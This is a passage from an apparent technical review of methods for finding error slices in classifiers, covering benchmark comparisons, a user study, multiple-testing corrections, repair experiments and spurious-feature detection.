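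Rare subgroups were generally the hardest to find, and every kind of slice was harder to find when the planted fault was weak. When all methods used the same embeddings, Domino's mixture model reached a precision-at-10 of 0.64 on rare and mislabelled slices of photographs, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best. But the mixture model had no such lead on spurious correlations, which make up more than half of the benchmark.

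### A complete list of failures

Plumb and colleagues designed SpotCheck so they could also count false reports. They trained 100 models to say whether a synthetic picture contains a square, and planted one to three error slices in each model. Every method could report up to ten slices. A reported slice counted as a match if at least 80% of its members belonged to one true slice. A true slice counted as found if its matches together covered at least 80% of it.

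Plumb and colleagues then planted failures in models trained on COCO photographs. One model had to detect animals, and its training labels were wrong for all zebras and for all elephants pictured with people. Because real photographs are harder, they lowered both thresholds to 50%, but discovery rates still fell sharply.

| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO |
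|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The false discovery rates are probably too low. Plumb and colleagues left out every model for which a method found no true slice, because they had no clear way to decide how many of its reports to count. For the other models, they counted only the top-ranked reports that the method needed to reach its discovery rate. An auditor who doesn't know the true slices can't tell where to stop and may read all ten reports.

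The COCO column has no matching false discovery rate because nobody has a complete list of those models' failures. Making one would require measuring each model on every group of photographs a person could describe. COCO labels 91 types of object, so pairs of types alone give 4,095 groups, and photographs also differ in lighting, angle and much else that the labels omit.

A model trained on real photographs doesn't always learn the failures that researchers try to plant. In the COCO experiments, only 65 of the 90 models learned all of their planted failures, and Plumb and colleagues dropped the other 25. The remaining models had more broad failures, such as "zebras", than narrow ones, such as "elephants with people", so the COCO discovery rates favour methods that are good at finding broad slices.

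All four methods found a smaller share of the true slices as the number of planted slices rose from one to three, mainly because they often merge several true slices into one. Suppose two true slices hold 50 images each and a method reports them as a single slice of 100. Its precision for each is 50%, so under the 80% rule it has found neither slice and its report counts as false, although all 100 images belong to real failures.

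Narrow slices are harder to find because they are smaller. If each attribute appears in half of all pictures, a combination of five attributes picks out 1 picture in 32, and a combination of seven picks out 1 in 128. Spotlight was the only method tested on SpotCheck that did not get worse as slices became narrower, and its results depended on the minimum region size. Two settings of that size gave almost the same average discovery rate but quite different rates for broad and narrow slices.

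Plumb and colleagues saw both effects again on COCO when they changed one factor at a time. Domino beat PlaneSpot when a model had a single broad failure, but PlaneSpot did better when the model had several. They point out that earlier benchmarks, including Domino's, plant only one failure per model, so they may make the methods look better than they are.

The number of failures a model has depends partly on how failures are defined. *HiBug2* (2025) introduced a method that describes each image with tags and looks for combinations of tags with many errors. It reports that fixing one slice also improved the model on other slices that shared a tag with it. Several slices may therefore have the same underlying cause, so a discovery rate that counts them separately does not measure the share of faults found.

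### Rankings that change with the benchmark

PlaneSpot came first on SpotCheck but last in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which compared four methods on 886 publicly available settings from the Domino benchmark. The paper's own method, MCSD, looks for high-loss inputs that are close neighbours in an outside embedding. The table gives the mean precision-at-10.

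| Method | Spurious correlation | Rare subgroup | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Domino | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Spotlight | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

In 2026, Konforti and colleagues made another comparison on four datasets, each with two known error slices. In Waterbirds, the slices are land birds over water and water birds over land. In the celebrity photographs, where the model predicts a person's sex, they are women with heavy makeup and blond men. In MetaShift, they are cats outdoors and dogs indoors. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits. The researchers coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red and made pairs of 2s scarce, so the error slices are pairs of 2s and pairs of 1s that are not red.

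The next table shows results for concept bottleneck models whose concept predictor was trained first. In each cell, the first number is precision-at-10 and the second is precision over the whole reported slice. K-means is a baseline that does not use information about errors.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.03 |
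| Celebrities | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.13 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.08 |

Spotlight found 79% of the planted slices on SpotCheck but does no better than k-means here. Its precision-at-10 never exceeded 0.25 on any of the four datasets, whether Konforti and colleagues used ordinary classifiers or concept bottleneck models. They suggest that a high loss gives too little information about which kind of failure an input belongs to.

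The two numbers in a cell can differ widely. On Waterbirds, seven of the ten images that Domino ranks as most typical belong to the true slice, but only 17% of the images in the whole reported slice do. An auditor who looked at the top ten images would probably name the failure correctly, but measuring the model's accuracy on the whole slice would mostly measure it on images outside the true slice.

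Several choices favoured CB-SLICE, besides the use of concept lists that already contained the relevant attributes. It clusters only misclassified inputs, and Konforti and colleagues think this probably explains much of its lead. They also chose the number of slices for Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight and k-means by the silhouette score, which doesn't account for errors and may not suit methods built around errors. The known slices are also less severe than the near-total failures that SpotCheck plants, since the Waterbirds model still classified about 80% of land birds over water correctly.

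CB-SLICE also returned slices that matched neither of the known ones, and Konforti and colleagues present some of these as previously unknown failures. They had no ground truth for these slices, so they judged them only by example. In one example, the model classified land birds as water birds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. This explanation is plausible because about 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized are water birds. But an example does not show how often the model makes this mistake, or what share of such slices are real failures.

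In all of these comparisons, the researchers' own method ranked first or close to it. This could happen without anyone choosing the tests unfairly, because people who build a method usually have a certain kind of failure in mind and tend to build or choose benchmarks that contain it. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect can't tell which ranking applies.

### Natural failures and human readers

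In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slices help people find failures that nobody planted. They trained a model to recognise objects in COCO photographs and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photographs of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they drew random sets of photographs that the model had got wrong, for a total of 60 slices, 20 from each source.

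Fifteen computer science students each saw twelve slices, with 20 photographs from each, without knowing which method had produced them. For every slice, they described a group of photographs on which they thought the model did badly, and marked which of the 20 fitted the description. The study collected 180 of these hypotheses, three per slice.

Johnson and colleagues then tested the hypotheses. For each one, they used CLIP to rank photographs of the same object by how well they fitted the description, and checked the best matches by hand to collect up to 40. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap between the model's accuracy on these photographs and its accuracy on the 100 that best fitted the plain description "a photo of" the object exceeded 20 points. They could not find 15 matching photographs for 44 of the 180 hypotheses, which left 136 to test.

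The testable hypotheses were correct 73% of the time for Domino's slices, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The order stayed the same when Johnson and colleagues set the required gap anywhere from 10 to 50 points.

About a third of the time, a student who looked at 20 random errors, without any clustering, described a group on which the model really did do much worse. PlaneSpot's 14-point advantage over this could be due to chance. Domino's 38-point advantage is much harder to attribute to chance. Johnson and her three co-authors are the same four people who developed PlaneSpot.

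The percentages depend heavily on how one picks the test photographs. CLIP tends to return clear, typical views, which are easier to recognise for most objects. The model recognised 98% of the giraffes in the comparison sample but 83% of all giraffes. Johnson and colleagues compared one CLIP sample with another so that this bias would affect both. When they compared the matching photographs with all photographs of the object, the share of correct hypotheses fell to 53% for Domino, 41% for PlaneSpot and 20% for random errors. When they also changed the search to favour photographs that fitted the hypothesis better than the plain name of the object, the shares rose to 89%, 67% and 48%. Domino had the highest share in all three versions of the test.

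The study is also small, covering one model and five types of object. Its statistical tests treat the hypotheses as independent even though three students saw each slice, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported standard errors of about seven points. The students knew machine learning, but recognising giraffes takes no special expertise, so a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better or worse.

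Students found Domino's and PlaneSpot's slices easier to describe than random errors. On average, their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs, compared with 9 for random errors. But descriptions that fitted more photographs were no more likely to be correct. The correlation between the two was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Of the descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices that fitted at least 15 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of those slices.

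The students often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three gave different ones for 30%. Everyone recognised "broccoli on pizza", but another PlaneSpot slice produced three separate explanations. Johnson and colleagues used a generous standard for agreement, counting two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators judged them to be.

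Two auditors may receive the same output from the same method and form different beliefs about the model, at most one of which may be right. A test that scores only the slice can't capture this disagreement. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use it by treating each auditor's description as a separate hypothesis to check.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

A coherent slice can misrepresent a model's failures because the method chose its members partly for their errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If a method returns only the misclassified 10%, the slice is coherent and the model is wrong on every photograph in it, so a reader would naturally conclude that the model can't handle such photographs at all.

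Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of zebra photographs, whether or not they include people. Given 200 photographs of zebras with people, a slice made up only of errors would contain 20 photographs and leave out the 180 the model classified correctly. The slice would be perfectly coherent and have a 100% error rate, but the hypothesis it suggests, that the model does worse on zebras when people are present, would be false.

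Methods that favor errors when forming slices tend to inflate the slices' error rates. The stronger this preference, the less a slice's error rate indicates about the group its description names. CB-SLICE is the extreme case because it clusters only errors, so its slices always have a 100% error rate, which gives no information about those groups.

The effect persists when the method runs on more data if it again uses errors to choose a slice's members. Choosing inputs by the description alone, without checking whether the model got them right, avoids this. Johnson and colleagues did so, but they searched the same pool of photographs that the methods had used, so their samples could include some of the errors that had suggested the hypothesis.

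Because of the selection effect, a high precision score is also not enough. All 20 misclassified photographs belong to the group "zebras with people", so precision for that group is 100%, but they cover only a tenth of the group. SpotCheck's rule that reports must cover most of a true slice would catch this problem. However, the effect hardly arises with SpotCheck's planted slices, because they contain almost nothing but errors and a method that returns only errors leaves out very little. The effect can be large for a natural failure that affects only some members of a group.

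### Slices in X-rays and text

Yu and colleagues also ran the four methods on classifiers with no planted failures. One classifier judged whether chest X-rays showed illness, and another whether online comments were toxic. For each type of input, they compared the model's accuracy on the worst slice each method found with its accuracy on all inputs of that type. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, and a negative gap means the model did better on the slice than overall.

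| Method | Ill patients | Healthy patients | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 14.0 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 30.1 |
| Spotlight | 26.0 | 26.1 | 12.6 | −0.1 |
| PlaneSpot | 2.7 | 21.5 | 14.9 | −5.6 |
| Domino | 14.0 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 3.0 |

Ten of the sixteen slices have a gap of at least ten points, the threshold that Eyuboglu and colleagues used. Two are not error slices. For example, PlaneSpot's slice of non-toxic comments had 96.5% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for all non-toxic comments. Domino, which did best with human readers in the COCO study, reached ten points in only one of four cases.

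An accuracy gap on a slice doesn't confirm the description people give the slice. The sampled X-rays from MCSD's slice of ill patients were all frontal views, and those from its slice of healthy patients were all taken from the left side. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that MCSD finds coherent patterns. But they report accuracy on the slices, not on all frontal views of ill patients or all side views of healthy ones. Because MCSD looks for examples with high loss, that selection could account for some or all of the gap.

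Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten comments from MCSD's slice and ten ordinary toxic comments, and asked for the main difference. ChatGPT mentioned a defence of marginalised groups. The researchers then read the comments themselves and confirmed that most of those in the slice were positive about minorities. They infer that the model tends to treat such comments as non-toxic even when some are toxic. Testing this would require collecting toxic comments that are positive about minorities, whether or not the model had misjudged them, and counting how many it labels non-toxic.

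MCSD needs only a loss for each input, so it can also handle tasks other than classification. On a model that locates objects in driving scenes, it returned night-time images for both pedestrians and traffic lights. The model's average precision, a standard detection score, was 54% on the pedestrian slice and 71% overall, plausibly because of poor light. *GH-ESD* (2025) has since introduced GESD, a benchmark for methods that look for failures on individual objects within an image.

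Yu and colleagues deliberately put more weight on coherence than on the size of the gap, and they propose a coherence score that doesn't require knowing the true slices. It counts how many of each member's nearest neighbours are also in the slice. On the Domino benchmark, this score ranked the four methods in almost the same order as precision did. But MCSD directly maximises the score, so it would be expected to lead. And if coherence doesn't predict correctness, as Johnson and colleagues found, a slice with a higher score is easier to describe, but the description is no more likely to be true.

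Hua, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, checked slices on separate data more directly. They introduced Edisa, a method related to Domino that uses the model's confidence as well as its errors, and tested it on nine language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they trained classifiers based on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Edisa formed its slices on labelled data, then sorted new inputs without using their labels and flagged those that fell into an error slice. It therefore could not select new inputs by checking whether the model got them wrong.

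| How inputs were flagged | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63% | 57% | 51% |
| Domino | 51% | 47% | 38% |
| Lowest confidence | 51% | 50% | 47% |
| At random | 31% | 32% | 18% |

Each figure is the average share of flagged inputs that the model got wrong. Both methods beat random choice by a wide margin, so the slices captured something that carried over to new inputs. But Domino did no better than flagging the inputs on which the model was least confident, which requires only the model's outputs. Edisa beat that baseline by 4 to 12 points. Some individual results rest on very few inputs; for ELECTRA on the grammar task, Edisa flagged only six.

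Flagging individual errors is easier than identifying their causes. Hua and colleagues also built test sets in which some misclassified texts shared a known feature, such as a negation or a mention of a particular religion, and checked whether the error slices picked out these target texts. On average, Edisa's slices contained 59% of the targets, but only 19% of the texts in the slices were targets. Domino's figures were 54% and 19%. An auditor reading these slices would have to spot the shared feature among many texts that lacked it.

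### Planted and natural failures compared

These numbers can't be combined into a single success rate because they measure different things. Domino found 36% of the planted slices in its own benchmark, 64% in SpotCheck and 38% in COCO. When people used its slices to describe natural failures, between 53% and 89% of the testable descriptions were correct. A method can miss most failures and still be right about many of those it reports. So a slice that passes a check is informative, but an auditor who finds nothing with such a method has learned little about whether the model has failures.

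No study measures what share of a model's natural failures a method finds, because no complete list of those failures exists. Results on planted failures are the only guide, and Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether planted failures resemble natural ones. Their own results give reason for caution about the highest discovery rates. PlaneSpot's rate fell from 88% to 48% when they moved from synthetic pictures to photographs, even though they planted the failures in the same way and had relaxed the criteria.

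COCO offers the closest comparison between planted and natural failures, since the same four researchers used it to study both. PlaneSpot found 48% of the planted slices, and Domino found 38%. On natural failures, people formed correct hypotheses 73% of the time with Domino and 49% with PlaneSpot. The second difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the two studies measured different things, so this may not be a true reversal. A reversal is plausible, though, because planting a failure by mislabelling a whole group sets that group apart in the model's own activations, which PlaneSpot uses. A natural failure may affect only some members of a group and leave much less of a trace in those activations. Domino uses embeddings from a separate model, CLIP, and can still bring such a group together if CLIP gives its members similar embeddings.

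## Confirming a slice on fresh data

Suppose a model gets 10% of inputs wrong, with no pattern to its mistakes, and an auditor splits 4,000 test inputs at random into 100 clusters of 40. The average cluster contains four errors, but some contain more. The probability that a given cluster contains at least eight is

$$P(X\ge 8)=\sum_{k=8}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{40-k}\approx 4.2\%$$

so about four of the 100 clusters will look at least twice as bad as average, though nothing is wrong with any of them.

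The auditor can check by collecting 40 fresh inputs for each of those four clusters. Each cluster has a 4.2% chance of showing eight or more errors again, so the chance that at least one false slice passes the check is about 16%.

Clustering that uses the errors can produce many more false clusters. The model gets about 400 of the 4,000 inputs wrong, and a method that grouped inputs only by whether the model got them wrong would fill ten clusters with only errors. Domino and PlaneSpot weigh errors against similarity, so they fall between this extreme and random clusters. The check on fresh inputs still works if the auditor assigns them to clusters without looking at the errors. But if ten false clusters are tested instead of four, the chance that at least one passes rises to 35%.

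Forty inputs are also too few to confirm a moderate fault. A real slice with a 20% error rate would show eight or more errors only 56% of the time, so the check would reject it 44% of the time.

### Correcting for the number of tests

An auditor can also require stronger evidence when there are more candidate slices. The usual measure of evidence is the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as bad. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that eight tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

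Chung and colleagues' system, Slice Finder, searches tables of data for slices such as "country = Germany and gender = male". It tests whether the model's average loss is higher inside the slice than outside. It also requires the difference to be large relative to the spread of the losses, because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. They compared three ways to correct for the number of tests.

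Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 100 clusters, a 5% rate becomes 0.05% per test, and a cluster of 40 inputs then needs at least 12 errors to pass. A real slice with a 20% error rate would have that many errors only 9% of the time. If the auditor instead picks four candidates on one dataset and tests only those on another, the permitted rate is 1.25% per test, and 10 errors in 40 inputs are enough. The real slice would still pass only 27% of the time with 40 fresh inputs, but about 95% of the time with 200.

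The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false slices among those reported, instead of the chance of any false slice at all. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

where α is the permitted share. It then accepts the first k slices. With 100 tests and α = 5%, a lone slice needs a p-value of 0.05%, as under Bonferroni, but ten slices can all pass if none has a p-value above 0.5%.

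Both methods require the number of tests in advance. Alpha-investing doesn't, so it suits an auditor who keeps testing new slices. It starts with a budget of error probability, uses some on each test, and adds to the budget whenever a test gives a significant result. Slice Finder risks the whole budget on each test and starts with large, simply defined slices, on the assumption that most real problems will turn up early.

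In Slice Finder's experiments on census data, alpha-investing and Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the real slices than Bonferroni but also accepted more false ones. The paper elsewhere calls Bonferroni's false discovery rate high, which is unlikely because Bonferroni is the strictest of the three. Alpha-investing was slightly more accurate overall. Slice Finder tests only slices that have already shown a large difference on the same data. This selection favours differences that are large by chance, and the corrections don't account for it, so the true false discovery rate may exceed the nominal one.

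Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici (2021), in *FreaAI*, use a test based on the hypergeometric distribution. It asks how often a random draw from the test set, of the same size as the slice, would contain so few correct answers. If the model is right on K of N inputs in total, and on k of the n in the slice, the p-value is

$$p=\sum_{x=0}^{k}\frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

In one of their examples, a credit model is right on 230 of 300 loan applicants but on only 14 of the 21 in a slice, where one would expect about 16. The p-value is 0.193, so chance could easily explain the gap. A slice twice as large with the same accuracy, 28 out of 42, would be stronger evidence, with a p-value of about 0.076. (The paper gives 0.04, which is roughly the probability of 27 or fewer.)

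FreaAI also shows that a p-value means little after a search for slices. One version trains decision trees to separate the model's errors from its correct answers, then applies the hypergeometric test to the resulting slices on the same data. It reported 185 significant slices for the credit model, which had made about 70 mistakes. Many of these slices must overlap, and an unknown number are false positives. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet correct for multiple tests and describe the p-value as an initial sanity check.

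Overlap matters because tests on slices that share inputs are not independent, and the standard Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee does not cover every kind of dependence. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang et al., 2026) uses e-BH, a variant whose guarantee holds under any dependence. It replaces p-values with e-values, which average at most 1 when there is no real effect. An e-value is like the money a gambler would have after starting with $1 and betting that the effect is real. With ten hypotheses and a permitted false discovery rate of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 100, while five discoveries need at least 20 each.

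Madras and colleagues applied this to searches in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour. The searches had false discovery rates of 40% to 95%. When they used half the queries to propose patterns and half to test them, e-BH brought the rate down to about the 10% target. This reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries. Their method, DISCO, recovers some of this loss by adjusting for the number of hypotheses it tested instead of a limit set in advance.

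### Testing a description

Confirming a cluster on fresh data shows that the model does worse in a region of the embedding space, but the description of that region could still be wrong. To test the description, an auditor has to select inputs by the description alone, as Johnson and colleagues did in their user study.

One way to confirm a slice is to search existing data for everything that fits it. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, built SemSlicer to do this for text. The auditor enters a criterion such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question. A large language model answers the question for a few examples, and a smaller, cheaper model uses those answers as a guide to label the whole dataset. Sorting 6,000 comments by one criterion cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

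The labels are imperfect but often good enough. On 26 slices with known members, SemSlicer's best version without human help had an average F1 score of 72%. (F1 combines precision with the share of true members found.) The model under test did significantly worse than average on seven of these slices, and SemSlicer's versions revealed all seven. For example, a hate-speech detector was right on 69.4% of all texts but only 53.3% of texts about trans people, and its accuracy on SemSlicer's version of that slice was 52.7%. There was one false alarm, for texts about gay people. The detector was right on 70.6% of them, but its accuracy on SemSlicer's mislabelled version of the slice was 63.8%.

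Seeing the full slice can also lead the auditor to revise the description. A researcher who asked SemSlicer for texts about gender found that many merely contained gendered pronouns, and realised they were really interested in power imbalances. Revising a criterion like this is sensible, but every revision adds a test. An auditor who keeps rewording a description until a gap appears is again searching for clusters that show a gap by chance.

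If the test set contains too few examples, the auditor can search a larger collection. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco et al., 2022) introduced AdaVision, which uses CLIP to search five billion web images for matches to a description. The user marks some of the model's answers as right or wrong, and AdaVision then looks for images similar to the failures. In a study with 40 participants, people found nearly twice as many failures this way as with a plain search. For instance, they found that a leading image classifier tended to predict "microwave" for images of empty kitchen counters.

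Gao and colleagues report failure rates two to three times higher in the groups people found with AdaVision than in those found by Domino. They argue that methods like Domino can overfit to a few errors, especially when the test set is small or the model is nearly perfect on it. AdaVision also has a selection effect, because it steers the search towards images similar to earlier failures. The share of failures in a search session therefore overstates how often the model fails on the group, and a fair estimate needs a new sample of images chosen because they match the group's description.

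There may be no real examples of a rare subgroup. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) proposes generating them with a text-to-image model, using the subgroup's description as the prompt. Some images will not match the prompt, and careful wording reduces this problem without removing it. Generating enough images for every combination of attributes also takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues therefore generate a batch, test the classifier on it, and use the results to choose the next combination. A classifier may also fail on generated images because they look artificial, so the auditor should compare its results on the subgroup with its results on ordinary images from the same generator.

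None of these methods shows that the attribute in the description causes the errors. *HiBug2* reports that BLIP, a model that relates images to text, tends to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture includes a man-made object, such as a zoo's iron fence. But zoo photographs may also differ from wild ones in lighting, distance and pose. An auditor could erase only the fence from each photograph and compare the model's answers before and after. If this corrected 30 answers out of 100 and made two correct ones wrong, the fence would be part of the cause. Erasing another object of similar size would show whether the editing itself changes the answers. The same approach works with prompts for language models.

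### Proposing descriptions before looking at errors

*GH-ESD*, from researchers at Apple, starts with descriptions instead of clusters, reversing the usual order. It was designed for models that locate or outline objects. These models' failures often depend on how objects relate to each other, such as when a person partly hides a bicycle.

GH-ESD gets its hypotheses from two sources. A large language model reads a short account of the task and lists conditions likely to cause trouble, such as "bicycle at night". Separately, a model that handles both images and text describes regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses. For each hypothesis, GH-ESD then goes through the objects in the test set and asks an image-and-text model whether the object fits. The match score compares that model's raw scores, z, for answering "yes" and "no":

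$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as objects match it more closely. GH-ESD takes the objects with a match score above 0.5, sorts them by score, and fits a straight line to errors against score in a window that slides along the list. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. This test confirmed that dumpsters resembling trucks cause errors. It rejected "very distant cars", where the trend was inconsistent, and was inconclusive for "cars occluded severely by trees" because there were too few examples.

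GH-ESD doesn't derive its hypotheses from the errors, so the test data are still fresh when it uses them. Its weak point is that it takes the steepest slope. Windows can contain as few as five objects, so a few errors in the right place can make one of many short windows steep by chance. A variant that uses a rank correlation between score and error, with a significance threshold, is less prone to this problem. It performed about as well, with an F1 score of 0.78 against 0.77 for the slope, and its results remained stable under Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

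To evaluate GH-ESD, the researchers built GESD, a benchmark of more than 12,000 everyday photographs, driving scenes and pictures of faces. They pooled the errors of four object detectors and one model that outlines objects. Three experienced researchers studied the errors and wrote 21 slice descriptions for detection and 21 for outlining, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. For every object outside these slices, the team then replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers. The errors in GESD are natural, but its list of slices is complete only because this step removed every error that fitted no description.

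The table gives precision at 5, 10 and 20 for object detection. HiBug is the predecessor of the tag-based HiBug2, and FACTS clusters CLIP embeddings.

| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| HiBug2, with the same language model | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| HiBug, adapted | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| FACTS, adapted | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

GH-ESD beats HiBug2 by 0.10 in precision-at-10 but by almost nothing in the top five. The hypotheses that the language model wrote without seeing any images scored 0.62 on their own, about the same as HiBug2's full search. Hypotheses based on image descriptions scored 0.21 on their own, but adding them raised the overall score to 0.73.

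GH-ESD also produced far fewer slices than HiBug2, 102 compared with 3,666. A language model judged that 74% of GH-ESD's slices matched a true slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. The same model had written GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its judgments may have been biased towards their phrasing.

These results suggest that proposing and testing descriptions can compete with clustering, but the comparison is uneven. FACTS was built for whole images, and the researchers adapted it by counting an image as an error if the detector got any object in it wrong. GESD's slices began as sentences written by people, which suits a method that starts from sentences. Clustering did much better when the benchmarks used whole images. On Waterbirds, Domino, FACTS and GH-ESD all had perfect precision-at-10. On NICO++, a set of photographs with planted correlations, the scores at the strongest correlation were 0.69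 for GH-ESD, 0.62 for FACTS and 0.27 for Domino.

None of the methods in the GESD comparison clustered the detectors' own activations, so the comparison doesn't show whether clustering them would have revealed more. GH-ESD can also miss failures that neither the language model nor the image descriptions suggest, and finding such failures is the main reason to examine activations.

### Repair as a test

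If a slice reflects a real weakness, training the model on more examples from the slice should improve its performance on other examples that fit the slice's description. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on failures that people had found with AdaVision. Its accuracy on unseen examples from the same groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, with no loss of overall accuracy on ImageNet.

A good repair test also needs a comparison with other extra training data. HiBug2 added 500 images from the worst slices to a bear classifier's training data, and accuracy on separate test images rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images instead raised it to 81.7%. The slices therefore helped to choose useful data, but this doesn't confirm their descriptions, because any method that picks out difficult images might give a similar benefit.

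GH-ESD retrained a detector with extra weight on images of bicycles partly hidden by people. The detector's average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on bicycle images. But the two runs used different training methods, and the weighted run had a learning rate five times as high, so the extra weight on the slice may not explain the whole gain.

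Repair can also show whether two slices share a cause. HiBug2 reported 1,086 error slices for the bear classifier, counting any combination of three tags with at least ten images and accuracy at least 20 points below average. If a model is right 78% of the time, a random set of ten images would score that low about 5% of the time, so some of these slices are probably due to chance. Others may be different tag combinations that capture the same fault.

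The researchers fine-tuned the classifier on 20 new pictures from one slice, white teddy bears sitting down. Accuracy on that slice rose from 50.0% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on error slices that shared a tag with it, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on error slices that shared none. The researchers conclude that error slices are not distinct bugs.

This is a single experiment, and all 20 pictures showed teddy bears, so the classifier may just have become more likely to answer "teddy bear". That would help on slices with many teddy bears and hurt on the others. Fine-tuning on 20 teddy bears that are neither white nor sitting would help test this explanation. If accuracy on white, sitting teddy bears improved just as much, the classifier's problem would be with teddy bears in general, and the slice's description would be too narrow.

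## Detecting spurious features before they cause errors

Nearly every method described so far relies on errors at some stage. A model that uses a spurious feature may make no errors in testing, because the test set usually comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same correlation. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could measure the chest-drain shortcut only because a fifth of the collapsed lungs in their test set had no drain.

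About 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, and photographs of other classes don't show that kind of feeder. A classifier that labels a photograph "hummingbird" whenever it detects a feeder will be right on test photographs collected in the same way. It misclassifies photographs of a feeder with no hummingbird, but the test set contains none. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues call this a spurious class extension in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), and contrast it with a feature that two classes share, such as the water jets in photographs of fireboats and fountains. Jets are more common in the fireboat photographs, so classifiers mistake some fountains for fireboats, and these errors lower test accuracy.

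The shared correlation also affects developers' choice of model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation data often contain the same correlation, so a model that relies on the shortcut keeps its high score throughout development. To catch such a model before deployment, an auditor has to examine which features it uses rather than which inputs it gets wrong.

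### Clustering heatmaps

A heatmap marks how much each part of an image contributed to a model's answer. People can inspect heatmaps one at a time, but not for thousands of images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to group them automatically. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching people's reactions.)

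SpRAy makes its heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output score among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards, splitting each neuron's share R_j among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

If a neuron has a share of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. The pixels' shares add up to the original score.

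SpRAy then shrinks all the heatmaps for a class to the same small size and applies spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests the groups are well separated. Finally, a person looks at the heatmaps in each group and decides whether the model bases its answers on relevant features.

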